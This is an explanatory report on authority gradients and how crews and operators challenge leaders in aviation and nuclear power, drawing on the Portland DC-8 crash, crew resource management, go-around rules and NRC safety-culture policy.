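# Authority gradients and challenge culture in aviation, nuclear power and frontier AI labs

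## What an authority gradient is and why leaders' confidence needs a check

An authority gradient is the difference in rank, experience and status between a leader and the rest of a team. The idea comes from aviation, where it helps explain why copilots sometimes fail to correct a captain's mistakes. It has since been adopted in medicine, the armed forces and business. A gradient is steep when juniors hesitate to correct the leader, and flat when nobody clearly leads. It matters most where a mistake can kill many people, as in airliners and nuclear plants. It has recently become an issue for the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

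Airlines began to treat the problem as something they could train for after a crash at Portland, Oregon, on 28 December 1978.

### United Airlines 173

United Airlines Flight 173, a four-engined DC-8 with 189 people aboard, was a few minutes from landing when its crew lowered the landing gear. They heard a loud thump, the aircraft yawed to the right, and only the light for the nose gear came on. At 17:12 they told the controllers they had a gear problem and began to circle at 5,000 feet. A corroded joint had let the right gear fall freely, which disabled the switch for its indicator light. The gear was down, and the flight engineer checked the mechanical indicators on top of the wings, which showed it locked.

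According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979), the aircraft began circling with about 13,334 pounds of fuel and burned about 220 pounds a minute. At that rate, the fuel would last about an hour. The captain had 27,638 flying hours, the first officer 5,209, and the flight engineer, who managed the aircraft's systems, 3,895 in that job.

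The crew all heard the fuel figures. The first officer asked for the reading at 17:46 and again at 17:48, and was told 5,000 pounds both times. At 17:50 the captain asked the flight engineer for a landing weight, assuming they would fly another fifteen minutes and land with 3,000 or 4,000 pounds of fuel. The first officer asked, "Fifteen minutes?" The flight engineer objected more openly: "Fifteen minutes is gonna – really run us low on fuel here." He was right, since fifteen minutes would burn about 3,300 pounds and leave well under 2,000. But within half a minute the flight engineer read out a landing weight that assumed 3,000 pounds, and the captain then had him tell the company's Portland office to expect them with 4,000.

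At 17:56 the first officer asked again. The aircraft had 4,000 pounds of fuel left, enough for eighteen minutes' flying. The captain sent the flight engineer to check on the cabin, and discussed brakes and evacuation with the first officer. At 18:01, about five nautical miles from the airport, the first officer accepted a heading that led away from it, and the captain did not question it. The flight engineer returned and reported "about three on the fuel and that's it". The captain replied with an instruction about what to do with the fuel pumps after touchdown.

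Four minutes later he told a flight attendant that they would land in about five minutes. Almost as he spoke, the first engine began to fail. The first officer told him they were losing an engine. He asked why twice, and the first officer answered, "Fuel." The aircraft crashed in a wooded suburb six nautical miles from the airport, killing eight passengers, the flight engineer and a flight attendant.

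In safety work, challenging a leader means telling them that a decision or action looks wrong, and why, in time to change it. At 17:57, a crew member could have challenged the captain by saying something like, "We have eighteen minutes of fuel and we need to turn in now." Instead, the captain heard questions about a number he already had, one warning with no deadline, and one reading delivered with a hint of worry. United's operations manual already required crew members who noticed a departure from safe practices to advise the captain immediately.

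The reason the two juniors said so little is less clear than the usual retelling suggests. According to a box that accompanies AVweb's *Close-Up*, a reprint of the accident report, the first officer knew that fuel was low but failed to say so convincingly. The NTSB was more cautious. It named the captain's failure to monitor the fuel as the probable cause, and listed as a contributing cause the other two's failure either to grasp how critical the fuel had become or to get their concern across. Its analysis leaned towards the first explanation, on the grounds that somebody would have mentioned the time remaining if they had understood. The flight engineer's bewildered remark as the engines died, that there had been five thousand pounds in there, fits that reading. Portland is therefore an imperfect example of juniors who knew and did not dare to speak up. It looks more like three people who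 each had the fuel figure and left it to one another to work out how long the fuel would last.

The NTSB also described how a captain's confidence and a crew's silence can reinforce each other. A captain's stature and manner may pressure the others to agree with him, even if he does not intend it. They keep quiet or voice their concerns softly, and he may take this as confirmation that he is right. By the time he makes a serious error, he feels they have agreed with him for some time. The basic reason a leader's confidence needs an outside check is that some of it comes only from the crew's deference.

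The Board asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, to have airlines teach captains the merits of "participative management" and give the rest of the crew assertiveness training. *McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61*, the FAA's later review of the accident, recounts that NASA, which had been studying the same problem, held a workshop in 1979, and that United became the first airline to adopt the resulting training in 1981. Now known as crew resource management (CRM) and required by US regulations, the training teaches crews to share information, challenge one another and use everyone's knowledge. The FAA attributes it not only to the Portland accident but also to the 1972 loss of Eastern Air Lines 401, whose crew became so absorbed in a landing-gear light that they let a sound aircraft descend into the Florida Everglades.

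### Steep, flat and upside down

Writers usually credit the phrase "trans-cockpit authority gradient" to the British ergonomist Elwyn Edwards in the 1970s, but the original source is hard to trace. Antti, a contributor to the pilots' forum PPRuNe, looked for it in 2023, found only later works that cited it, and could not determine whether it dated from 1975 or 1988.

Rank is only part of what makes an authority gradient steep. Aviation Week's *Being a Better Captain, Part 2* adds age, experience, proficiency, confidence, assertiveness and even physical size, though it remarks that the scientists may have overcomplicated something simple. Investigators tend to cite flying hours. According to Flight Safety Foundation, the NTSB blamed a "steep authority gradient" for a first officer's silence before a 2009 crash at Lubbock, Texas, citing the captain's 13,935 hours and the first officer's 2,109.

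James Albright, a former US Air Force pilot who writes about flying, illustrates a steep authority gradient with a story from Robert Gandt's book *Skygods*. In 1971, a new first officer on his first trip for Pan Am watched his captain descend towards Honolulu without lowering the landing gear. He said nothing until 600 feet. When he asked about the gear, the captain swore at him and then called for it. Three days later, the chief pilot told the first officer to keep quiet if he wanted to keep his job. Later that year, the same captain descended too early on an instrument approach in a cargo aircraft and crashed, killing all four people aboard.

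An authority gradient can also be too flat, which can leave nobody in charge of noticing problems. Reducing the gradient was an early aim of CRM, according to Psych Safety's *CAP 737*, a summary of the UK regulator's handbook on human factors, but the handbook warns against flattening it too far. Its example is Delta 1141, which crashed at Dallas in 1988 after a crew on easy terms with one another let unrelated conversation continue at critical moments. Albright describes two pilots who hated confrontation and put every cockpit decision to a vote. They landed in Africa without enough fuel for the next leg because each had assumed that the other had arranged it.

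More rarely, the gradient is inverted and the junior pilot runs the flight. At Detroit in 1990, a Northwest captain was back from an absence of about six years and unsure of the airport. He followed the lead of his first officer, who had exaggerated his own record. They strayed onto a runway in poor visibility, and another airliner hit their plane.

Albright advises tilting the gradient slightly in the captain's favour. He presents this as a disagreement with the CRM textbooks, which recommend a flat gradient. Much of the difference is in wording, since both want someone clearly in command whom the others will readily correct. In the "flat" cockpit he quotes from the textbooks, the captain is still ultimately responsible and asks for and listens to the crew's views. Albright's preferred cockpit is much the same, though he adds that the captain's decision stands when time is short.

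Correcting a mistake requires one person to speak up and another to listen, and either can fail to do so. Safety voice is speaking up about a perceived hazard to someone of equal or higher standing. Safety listening is how that person responds, which can range from acting on the warning to ignoring or rejecting it. The NASA psychologist Foushee made much the same distinction, without using these terms, in *Dyads and Triads at 35,000 Feet* (1984). He described the second and third crew members as a backup that fails when they keep what they know to themselves or when the captain does not heed them.

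Foushee quotes confidential reports from two copilots that show the difference. One repeatedly passed on a speed restriction from air traffic control, but the captain did not listen and answered, "I'll do what I want." The other saw his captain climb through an assigned altitude and mentioned it too quietly for the captain to hear. He wrote that this captain was approachable and that he had no real reason to hold back, but that holding back was a bad habit he thought many copilots had. Foushee worried that a few captains like the first teach copilots to stay silent, and that those copilots then stay silent even with captains who don't discourage them from speaking. A friendly leader can therefore face an authority gradient that other leaders created.

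### Who decides, who knows and who answers for it

Authority to decide, knowledge of the matter and responsibility for the result are separate things, but people treat them as one because the same person so often has all three. Under US law, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the aircraft's operation, but the appointment cannot confer knowledge in the same way. The reference article *Authority Gradients* says that authority may rest on rank, role, ability or force of character, and does not always come with the competence to use it.

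At Portland the captain had the authority and the responsibility, but the flight engineer knew, or should have known, at least as much about the fuel, since his duties included monitoring the aircraft's range in terms of time and fuel flow. The captain had also told a company dispatcher on the ground that the aircraft had 7,000 pounds of fuel and would land at about 18:05. The dispatcher judged that the fuel would be low but sufficient, which was reasonable as long as they landed at that time.

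Keeping the three apart makes challenge much less awkward. A flight engineer who says "eighteen minutes" takes no authority away from the captain, who is still in command if he turns in on hearing it. A leader can also answer for the result without working everything out alone. But leaders can delegate too much. Aero Crew News' *Maintaining a Positive Intra Cockpit Gradient* warns captains against leaving decisions to an experienced first officer, because that responsibility is not theirs to give away.

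### Leaders who know more and leaders who know less

The leader in a cockpit is usually more expert and experienced than the person checking them. The check can still work because it seldom requires superior skill. The flight engineer could help a captain with 27,000 hours by reading a gauge, dividing by 220 and stating the answer firmly. Once told, the captain could have confirmed it in seconds from the instruments in front of him.

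Such a team goes wrong by deferring too much to real expertise. The FAA suggests that the captain's far greater experience may have made the other two readier to rely on him and slower to question him. Deferring is usually sensible for a junior, because if the captain seems unworried by something odd, the junior has most likely misunderstood it. But it can be deadly when the captain is calm because he is looking at something else and hasn't noticed the problem.

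In many companies, by contrast, the people who object know more about the matter than the person who will decide it. The chief executive may have come from finance, law or sales, or from a branch of engineering far from the one in dispute. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Company Authority Gradient* (2012) applied the cockpit term to airline management, focusing mainly on smaller operators in fast-growing regions. In this report, a non-technical leader is one who cannot personally judge whether a technical objection is right, however able that leader may be in general. This depends on the question, so a gifted software engineer is a non-technical leader when the argument is about metal fatigue.

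When the leader is not technical, the typical failure is that rank overrules expertise, and plain speaking does less to prevent it. A captain can check an objection by looking at the instruments, but a non-technical leader has no such check, even when an engineer explains the objection perfectly and in good time. The leader can only go by the engineer's tone of voice, the drawbacks of delay, and perhaps a second engineer who disagrees. Always giving way would not work either, because objectors are sometimes wrong and decisions would fall to whoever worried most. A non-technical leader therefore needs a trustworthy way to find out whether an objection is correct, and nothing in the original form of CRM, with its participative captains and assertive crews, was designed to provide one.

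A high-reliability organisation (HRO) runs hazardous technology with far fewer serious accidents than expected given its hazards. Researchers at Berkeley introduced the concept in the 1980s after working aboard US Navy aircraft carriers, among other places. One of the principles that Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later drew from such organisations is deference to expertise, which means letting the person who knows most about a problem decide what to do about it, whatever their rank. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* quotes Weick as saying that decision making should "migrate along with problems".

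By 17:57 at Portland the problem was fuel, so on this principle the decision would have passed to the flight engineer, provided he had done the calculation. Instead, the two juniors deferred to the captain, whose expertise was in flying the DC-8. The captain could at least have recognised a good answer, whereas a chief executive who hears one engineer say stop and another say go must first work out which of them is the expert.

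## The written rules of challenge on the flight deck

A captain can usually check a warning by glancing at an instrument, and airlines' rules for challenging captains depend on this. In the United States, the captain's authority comes from federal regulations, which have the force of law. Most of the detail on how to correct a captain is in the FAA's advisory circulars, which recommend procedures without requiring them, and in each airline's own manual, which tells its pilots what to do and often which words to use.

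### Command and control

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), an airline captain has "full control and authority in the operation of the aircraft, without limitation" over the other crew members in flight, including those whose jobs the captain is not licensed to do. In an emergency, the captain may depart from normal procedures as far as safety requires.

Either the captain or the first officer can handle the controls, and they normally take turns. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path. The pilot monitoring watches that path and the aircraft's systems, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary. Airlines used to call the pilot monitoring the "pilot not flying". The FAA preferred the new name in *AC 120-71A* (2003), since replaced, because research, accident data and pilots' own experience showed how much depended on that pilot's monitoring.

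Regulations now require the pilot who is not flying to monitor, but leave the details to the airline. The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) advises airlines to set out what the monitoring pilot should say, when, and how assertively. A first officer who tells the captain that the speed is high is then doing an assigned job, and the captain has the same duty when the first officer flies. The job may still be harder for the first officer, since a research review reported in Werfelman's *Role Playing* (2018) suggested that crews perform worse when the captain flies.

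### Callouts and limits

Airlines script much of what the monitoring pilot says as standard callouts, which are set phrases for particular events, such as passing a certain height. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a study for the Flight Safety Foundation, explains why it helps to make some callouts on every flight. If pilots always call out at 1,000 feet, silence there means that something is wrong, perhaps that one of them is incapacitated. If they speak only when the speed is too high, silence could mean that the speed is fine, that nobody has looked, or that the first officer is afraid to mention it. In Code7700's sample manual, *GAC Standard Callouts*, either pilot can respond to a missed callout by making it or by asking "callout?"

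Blajev and Curtis also argue that stating a fact instead of a judgment reduces the effect of a steep authority gradient. "Speed plus twenty-four" is easier for a junior to say than "I think you're coming in too fast". A published limit makes it easier still, because the first officer can say "we are outside the limit" instead of "I think you are wrong". A captain who gives way is then accepting only an instrument reading.

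The limits that matter most here apply to the last few miles before landing. An aircraft that arrives too high, too fast or not yet set up for landing may run off the runway, so airlines require a stabilised approach. The Flight Safety Foundation recommends that an aircraft be stable by 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud or poor visibility, and by 500 feet in clear conditions. To count as stable, it must be on the correct path and need only small changes in heading and pitch to stay there. Its landing gear and flaps must be set for landing, its engine power must be suitable, and the crew must have finished the checklists. It must descend no faster than 1,000 feet a minute and fly no slower than VREF, the reference landing speed. In Flying magazine's version of the criteria, the upper speed limit is 20 knots above VREF.

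These figures are industry practice, not law, and Twin & Turbine (2023) noted that the FAA suggests no height at which an approach should become stable. Some operators use two gates. *Stabilised Approach*, a reference article, explains that a crew that fails the "should" gate, typically at 1,000 feet, may continue if it corrects the problem. A crew that fails the "must" gate at 500 feet has to go around, abandoning the landing and climbing away to try again or go elsewhere.

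Either pilot may call for a go-around, and the pilot flying is supposed to obey at once. In a 2010 alert, the FAA urged airlines to put this rule in writing, and EASA, the European regulator, endorsed the advice in *Go-Around Callout and Immediate Response* (2010). The alert followed a 2007 accident in which a regional jet landed in snow with the first officer flying. At 80 feet the captain said he could not see the end of the runway and told the first officer to go around. The first officer answered that he could see it, landed, and ran off the far end. Telling first officers to be bolder would not have helped, because here the junior pilot overrode the senior one. The airline's CRM guidance had not included the rule that either pilot could call for a go-around, and its pilots later gave differing accounts of what a monitoring captain was supposed to do.

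### An approach that is too fast

Suppose a captain is flying an approach in clear weather while the first officer monitors. VREF is 130 knots, so the highest speed allowed is 150. The airline has a "should" gate at 1,000 feet and a "must" gate at 500.

At 1,000 feet the aircraft is doing 170 knots. The first officer says, "One thousand, speed plus forty." The captain says, "Correcting," and reduces power. This may not slow the aircraft enough. Aviation Week's *Three Steps to Stabilized Approaches, Part 3* cites a Flight Safety Foundation estimate that most aircraft can lose only 10 to 20 knots per nautical mile. On a normal three-degree descent, the aircraft covers about 1.6 nautical miles between 1,000 and 500 feet, so it will reach 500 feet at between 139 and 154 knots. The captain has answered the challenge and is acting on it, and may continue the approach.

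About 35 seconds later the aircraft reaches 500 feet at 154 knots. The first officer says, "Five hundred, speed plus twenty-four, unstable, go around." The captain should say, "Going around," add power and climb. Four knots over the limit might do no harm on a long, dry runway, but the airline's manual already requires a go-around, so the pilots do not have to judge the risk at 500 feet.

Now suppose the captain says nothing and keeps descending. The first officer repeats, "Unstable, go around." If the captain still does not respond, the first officer says, "I have control, going around," takes the controls and climbs. The aircraft is losing nearly 14 feet a second, so if each call and the wait after it take four seconds, the first officer takes control just below 400 feet. The first officer is now the pilot flying. The captain is now the pilot monitoring, but is still in command and responsible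 for the flight.

Under the two-challenge rule, a monitoring pilot should take over after two challenges without a response or a correction. The FAA recommends that airlines write down when a monitoring pilot should take over, and suggests this as one consideration, along with subtle incapacitation, in which a pilot looks normal but has stopped functioning properly. With the two-challenge rule, the first officer doesn't have to work out whether a silent captain has had a stroke or is ignoring them. The rule also covers a captain who replies "it's fine" and changes nothing.

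Under the rule, the first officer still has to judge when to take over. In the FAA's example, the monitoring pilot does so "if safety indicates", and the circular is only advisory, whereas the captain's authority is set by law. Sometimes there is also no time for two challenges. In 2019 the pilot flying an Atlas Air cargo jet reacted to an accidental switch into go-around mode by forcing the nose down. The aircraft was in a steep dive within seconds and crashed in Texas. The NTSB also cited the monitoring pilot's failure to take control, as the FAA later reminded airlines.

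### Whether the rules make the cockpit too flat

Albright, who wants the authority gradient to favour the captain slightly, argues that equality can stop pilots from challenging each other. His example is a Gulfstream business jet whose two pilots took turns as captain and flew as equals, though one was the other's boss. He thinks they began by skipping checklists, then dropped procedures such as checking the flight controls before take-off, and that neither was willing to correct the other. In 2014 they ran off the end of a runway at more than 150 knots, and everyone aboard died. He also warns that if a captain treats every decision as shared, the crew may ignore a valid order when it matters.

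In Aviation Week he describes an awkward variant in which the first officer is the captain's boss on the ground. If a mechanic asks the first officer whether a repair can wait, and the first officer decides, the captain loses some authority before the aircraft moves.

These are good reasons not to run a cockpit by vote, and the written rules don't require that. They let a first officer insist on abandoning a landing, but not on landing when the captain wants to go around. A mistaken go-around call usually uses some extra fuel and adds several minutes to the flight. The rules differ from Albright on urgency. He would have the crew defer to the captain when time is short, but obeying a go-around call matters most when there is least time to discuss it.

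### When no published limit applies

Many problems have no published limit. The crew at Portland, for instance, never agreed on a fuel quantity at which they would stop circling. For such cases, airlines teach crews to voice concerns in increasingly strong steps. One widely used sequence is PACE (probe, alert, challenge, emergency), which Robert Besco, a retired airline captain, proposed in the 1990s.

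At Portland, a probe might have been, "How much fuel do you want to land with?" An alert might have been, "We have 4,000 pounds, which is eighteen minutes." For a challenge, a crew member could have said, "If we keep circling we won't reach the runway, so we need to turn in now." The emergency step is an order, such as "Captain, turn towards the airport now", with the speaker ready to act. The first officer's "Fifteen minutes?" was a probe and the flight engineer's warning about running low was an alert, but neither man went on to the later steps. PACE gives a junior crew member something to say next when a hint has failed. It also helps a captain who knows the sequence judge how worried the speaker is. Working through the steps takes time, so a first officer at 400 feet should go straight to the last one.

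Captains can also invite correction before anything goes wrong. Pilots brief each other on the plan before departure and again before descent, and a captain might add, "If you see me miss something, say so, even if you're not sure." It helps more to name what the other pilot should watch for. Blajev and Curtis imagine an airline that requires a go-around if the aircraft has not touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. Before landing on a short, slippery runway, the crew would agree to allow no exceptions. On a long, dry one, they might agree on ten seconds if company guidelines allowed it. Either way, the crew sets the limit while the captain is still calm and not yet committed to landing.

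Challenge depends on pilots paying attention, which the sterile cockpit rule is meant to protect. Since 1981 US regulations have barred airline crews from anything not needed for the safe operation of the aircraft, including idle conversation, while taxiing, taking off and landing, and in all other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise. The rule also gives a junior pilot a polite way to stop a captain from chatting. Legitimate work can distract a crew too. The FAA describes an airline that required a passenger announcement on passing 10,000 feet, but dropped the requirement after finding that it took one pilot's attention away just when new altitude clearances and radio frequencies were likely.

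### The dispatcher on the ground

On scheduled flights, US regulations also give a say to the dispatcher, an FAA-licensed airline employee who plans each flight's route and fuel, checks the weather and follows the flight's progress from the ground. Under *Responsibility for dispatch release*, in the online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR), the captain and the dispatcher may sign the release for a flight only if both believe the flight is safe, so either can stop it from departing by refusing to sign. After departure, the dispatcher must tell the crew whatever they need to know for safety, and must cancel or replan the flight if either the captain or the dispatcher thinks it cannot continue as planned.

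The captain makes the final decision in an in-flight emergency. In a legal interpretation, the FAA (2010) explained that a dispatcher who learns of an emergency must notify the captain, find out what the captain has decided and record it, so the airline has a record even if the captain rejects the dispatcher's warning. The dispatcher cannot declare an emergency against the captain's judgment, and may act alone only when unable to reach the crew.

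The dispatcher's independence is limited because the same airline employs both the dispatcher and the captain and wants its flights to run on time. According to the FAA's *AC 120-101*, after Alaska Airlines 261 crashed in 2000, the NTSB recommended that the FAA tell airlines not to suggest continuing a flight for the sake of the schedule.

### What protects the person who speaks up

Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for aviation, and the copilots' accounts that Foushee quoted are reports of this kind. Pilots report to NASA because it has no power to punish them, and it removes their names before sharing the reports. Regulations bar the FAA from using the reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still put the violation on the pilot's record. But it normally grants limited immunity,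 waiving the penalty, if the pilot broke the rule inadvertently, reported it to NASA within ten days and has had no other violation in the past five years. Many airlines also run their own programmes, in which the company, the FAA and usually the pilots' union review reports together and prefer retraining to punishment.

These schemes are based on the idea of a just culture, which the European Union wrote into law in 2014. An organisation with a just culture does not punish people for honest mistakes consistent with their training and experience, but it does punish gross negligence and deliberate violations.

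These arrangements mostly protect people who admit their own errors. They help with challenge indirectly, since a first officer who went along with a bad approach can report it and the airline can find out where such approaches keep happening. They do much less for a first officer who has annoyed a captain. A federal whistleblower law of 2000 forbids airlines to retaliate against employees who report safety violations, but it offers a remedy only after the retaliation has happened. Albright writes in Aviation Week that strong unions can protect first officers from tyrannical captains, yet a bad review from one captain may still reach the chief pilot and other captains. In a small flight department, the captain may help decide the first officer's pay. For most first officers, the manual is probably better protection than any of this, because someone who took control after two unanswered calls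 can cite it.

### Why most crews land anyway

Despite these rules, most crews on unstable approaches land. Blajev and Curtis put unstable approaches at 3.5 to 4 per cent of all approaches and found that crews continue 95 to 97 per cent of them to a landing, so in every 1,000 approaches, crews abandon one or two of the roughly 40 that are unstable. A Flight Safety Foundation study covering sixteen years concluded that going around would have prevented 83 per cent of runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the end or side of the runway.

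Researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots about their most recent unstable approach. Some had both landed and gone around from unstable approaches in the past five years, and the researchers randomly chose which event each would describe. In this group, pilots describing a go-around rated the risk at 4.2 on a six-point scale, against 2.4 for those describing a landing. Their general willingness to challenge a colleague was almost the same, at 4.92 and 4.96. Across the whole survey, 56 per cent of pilots describing a go-around recalled somebody prompting the crew to go around, compared with 13 per cent of those describing a landing. More than half of the crews that landed had never discussed going around.

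The authority gradient plays some part in this, since the pilots who landed were more likely to say that the authority structure in the cockpit had inhibited them. But the results suggest that general boldness matters less than whether the crew thinks it is in danger and whether anyone says the words. However, the results rely on pilots' memories, and a pilot who landed safely has a reason to remember the risk as small.

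Many pilots also think the limits are unrealistic and believe they can correct excessive speed as late as 500 feet. Their view has some merit, because crews reported that about one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. Landing slightly over the speed limit on a long runway may therefore be safer than going around. Blajev and Curtis recommend criteria that no longer flag very low-risk approaches, along with automatic warnings that do not depend on either pilot's willingness to speak up.

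Airline managers have done little to make the limits credible. Most manuals require a go-around when an approach breaks a single criterion, but many airlines' flight-data systems flag only approaches that break more than one. Of 128 managers surveyed, only 14 gave a realistic figure for how often their own crews complied. A limit makes it easier to challenge the captain only while both pilots believe that crossing it matters. If crews land from at least 95% of unstable approaches, usually without harm, a first officer who insists on the rule is again questioning the captain's judgment.

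In April 2018 the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a joint body of US industry and government, set up a group to ask why crews still seldom went around when the guidelines called for it. Low compliance may not be inevitable. A couple of airlines told Blajev and Curtis that their crews went around nearly every time they should, though the figures were off the record and the airlines unnamed.

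## The written rules of challenge in nuclear power and the nuclear navy

A first officer can often settle an argument by reading out an airspeed. Operators in a nuclear control room can do the same with their instruments for fast problems, such as a loss of pressure. Slow problems, such as corrosion, may be visible only to engineers who inspect the plant during a shutdown. Nuclear rules therefore cover both the operators' right to stop a reactor at once and other people's right to be heard before it runs.

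### Stopping a reactor

In the United States, everyone who handles a power reactor's controls holds a personal licence from the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A reactor operator works the controls, and a senior operator, with a higher licence, directs the work. Regulations require a licensed operator at the controls and a senior operator in the control room while the reactor is running.

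Automatic systems shut the reactor down if, for example, its pressure or power crosses a set limit. An operator can also shut it down with a switch that sends the control rods into the core within seconds. An industry standard from 1976, which the NRC endorsed, gives operators the authority and the responsibility to shut the reactor down whenever they judge its safety to be in jeopardy. This is stop authority, the recognised right of a named person to halt an operation without first getting a superior's consent. Operators must also believe their instruments unless they can show that one is wrong.

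Plants also have published limits, like the gates on a landing approach. If one of the emergency diesel generators fails, a typical licence gives the plant 72 hours to repair it and, if the repair isn't finished by then, six more hours to shut the reactor down. In an emergency, a senior operator may approve a departure from the licence to protect the public, as a captain may depart from normal procedures.

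Stopping a reactor costs more than abandoning a landing. Lost power can cost the owner around a million dollars a day, and the fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so the cooling systems must keep working. Stopping the reactor over a false alarm therefore wastes a lot of money and puts some strain on the equipment. Plants try to keep operators willing to stop it anyway through what they call conservative decision-making. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US utilities founded in 1979, included it in a set of safety principles in 2004, and the NRC later matched these against its own. Operators facing uncertain conditions are expected to put the plant in a safe state, and senior leaders to back them. Everyone is expected to distinguish prudent choices from merely allowable ones.

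The NRC's version also says that a plant should require people to show that an action is safe before they proceed, instead of requiring objectors to show that it is unsafe. If two gauges disagree about the cooling water level, for example, the manager who wants to continue has to explain the disagreement, and an operator who wants to stop does not have to prove there is a leak. This helps a leader who cannot judge a technical objection, since it is much easier to recognise that a problem has not been explained yet than to recognise that the engineer is right.

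These rules still leave one person in charge. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, international investigators concluded that one senior member of the operating staff should have complete authority and responsibility for a plant's safety, according to Power Magazine's *Safety Culture*. INPO likewise wanted one person accountable for each important safety decision. Under its principles, review boards and outside advisers can supply information, but only line managers can give orders.

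### The shift technical advisor

Stop authority is of little use to operators who misunderstand what the reactor is doing. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control panel light suggested that the valve had closed, and a gauge suggested that the system held too much water. The operators cut back the emergency cooling, which had started automatically, and part of the core melted. The leak continued for more than two hours, until someone closed a second valve. This is usually credited to a supervisor who had just arrived and had not already accepted the first explanation.

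The NRC responded by requiring plants to add a shift technical advisor, and most had one on duty by early 1980. The advisor needed a degree in engineering or science, or equivalent training, and instruction in how the plant behaves in accidents. During an emergency, the advisor stands back from the controls, works out what is happening and tells the shift supervisor, who still makes the decisions.

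Unlike a junior operator who is asked to speak up, the advisor has a separate source of expertise, and challenging the crew's diagnosis is part of the job. But the supervisor can reject the advice, and in 1985 the NRC let plants give both jobs to one person if that person held a senior operator's licence. An advisor with that licence understands the control room better and may have more influence there, but one who is also directing the crew has less chance to stand back from events, which was the purpose of the advisor's job.

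### Naval Reactors

The US Navy deals with the problem by putting technically trained people in charge. Naval Reactors, a joint office of the Navy and the Department of Energy, controls the design, operation and safety of the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers. Admiral Hyman Rickover, an engineer, ran it from 1949 until 1982.

Rickover arranged to hear from people below him directly, without waiting for their managers to pass things on. His headquarters had few layers, and engineers responsible for particular components reported to him. Typists sent him pink carbon copies of his staff's draft letters and memos, so he could see their arguments before anyone revised them. His representatives at shipyards and contractors' plants also wrote to him, as did the captains of nuclear ships. He interviewed officers before admitting them to the programme.

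When Rickover left, a presidential order kept much of this in place, and Congress later made it permanent law. The director must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, and serves for eight years, twice the usual term of the Navy's top admiral. The director also has direct access to the secretaries of the Navy and of Energy. The long term makes it harder for a superior under schedule pressure to wait for a more agreeable successor. It also means a director who approves a shortcut will probably still be in the job when its consequences appear.

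The Navy expects sailors on board to practice "forceful backup", which means watching one another's work and correcting a mistake whoever makes it. A sailor repeats an order back before carrying it out, which gives an officer who misspoke a chance to hear the error. If the order would break a procedure, the sailor is supposed to object. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia found that leaders at Naval Reactors headquarters asked for minority opinions, and that managers had to look for weaknesses in the proposal themselves if nobody offered one.

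Rickover was famously harsh, so the authority gradient was steep. Engineers might dread challenging him, but they could still win the argument with a calculation, because he could follow technical arguments and wanted to hear them.

The Navy reports that it has never had a reactor accident. It is hard to say how much forceful backup has contributed to this, because the Navy also selects its people strictly, trains them for a long time and does not sell electricity. Crews have sometimes failed to meet the Navy's expectations. In 2007 the Navy removed the captain of the submarine USS Hampton after finding that sailors had skipped tests of the reactor's cooling water and falsified the records. Several people who should have corrected one another had gone along with the shortcut.

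### The questioning attitude

Civilian plants have many owners, and the NRC cannot choose their chief executives. It has instead tried to describe how people at a safe plant behave. According to NRC's *Safety Culture Common Language*, the agency began in 1989 with a policy on professional conduct in control rooms, after an incident at the Peach Bottom plant. In 1996, after managers at the Millstone plant retaliated against whistleblowers, it added a policy on the freedom to raise concerns. A broader statement in 2011 listed nine traits of a good safety culture. The NRC and the industry then agreed on a list, published in 2014, that added decision-making as a tenth trait and divided the ten into 40 attributes.

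The trait closest to challenge is the questioning attitude. The NRC's *Safety Culture Trait Talk*, a guide for people who work with nuclear materials, defines it as avoiding complacency and continually challenging existing conditions to find discrepancies that might lead to error. This means workers should stop when they meet something unexpected and investigate an odd reading before blaming the gauge. They should also offer opposing views when they think an assumption is wrong, and leaders have to ask for such views and reward those who offer them.

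In an invented case in the guide, a hospital physicist cannot transfer a cancer patient's treatment plan to the machine after a software upgrade and keeps getting an error message. He types the plan in by hand. The faulty software changes one of the settings, he does not notice, and the patient receives radiation in the wrong place. He treats the warning as an obstacle to getting the job done, so he never has an objection for a superior to silence, and assertiveness training would not have helped him.

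People with a concern need what the NRC calls a safety-conscious work environment, in which employees feel free to raise concerns with their managers or the NRC without fear of retaliation. According to *Safety Culture in the ROP*, an NRC training guide on the agency's inspection programme, the Reactor Oversight Process, managers must also review those concerns promptly, give them the right priority and report back. The definition therefore covers safety listening as well as safety voice. The NRC also asks plants for a way to raise concerns that bypasses the managers responsible for the problem.

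The NRC calls it a chilling effect when people come to believe that a plant discourages them from raising concerns. In 2013 it reported one among the security staff at the Palisades plant in Michigan, where workers thought the owner had dismissed several supervisors for raising concerns. An outside investigator hired by the plant concluded that the workers were wrong about the dismissals, but the NRC was worried about their belief because it would determine whether they spoke up. The owner drew up a plan to improve communication and training. Power Magazine reported that formal allegations from the plant fell from 11 in 2013 to two in 2016. Most of the people interviewed in late 2015 said they felt free to raise safety issues, which suggests that the number didn't fall because people had given up complaining.

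The policy statement is not a regulation, and the NRC does not fine a plant for lacking a questioning attitude. When inspectors find some other shortcoming at a plant, they can record which trait was missing. If the same weakness recurs, the NRC can press the owner to examine its safety culture.

### Protection against retaliation

Since 1978, federal law has forbidden nuclear employers from punishing workers for raising safety concerns, refusing to break nuclear safety law or helping with an investigation. A worker has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the employer to reinstate the worker and pay lost wages and damages. If the department has not decided within a year, the worker can take the case to federal court.

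A parallel NRC regulation allows the agency to fine the owner or suspend its licence. The regulation also bars owners from using employment contracts or settlements to stop workers from bringing safety information to the NRC. Another regulation requires owners to give their quality assurance staff enough independence from cost and schedule pressures to report problems freely.

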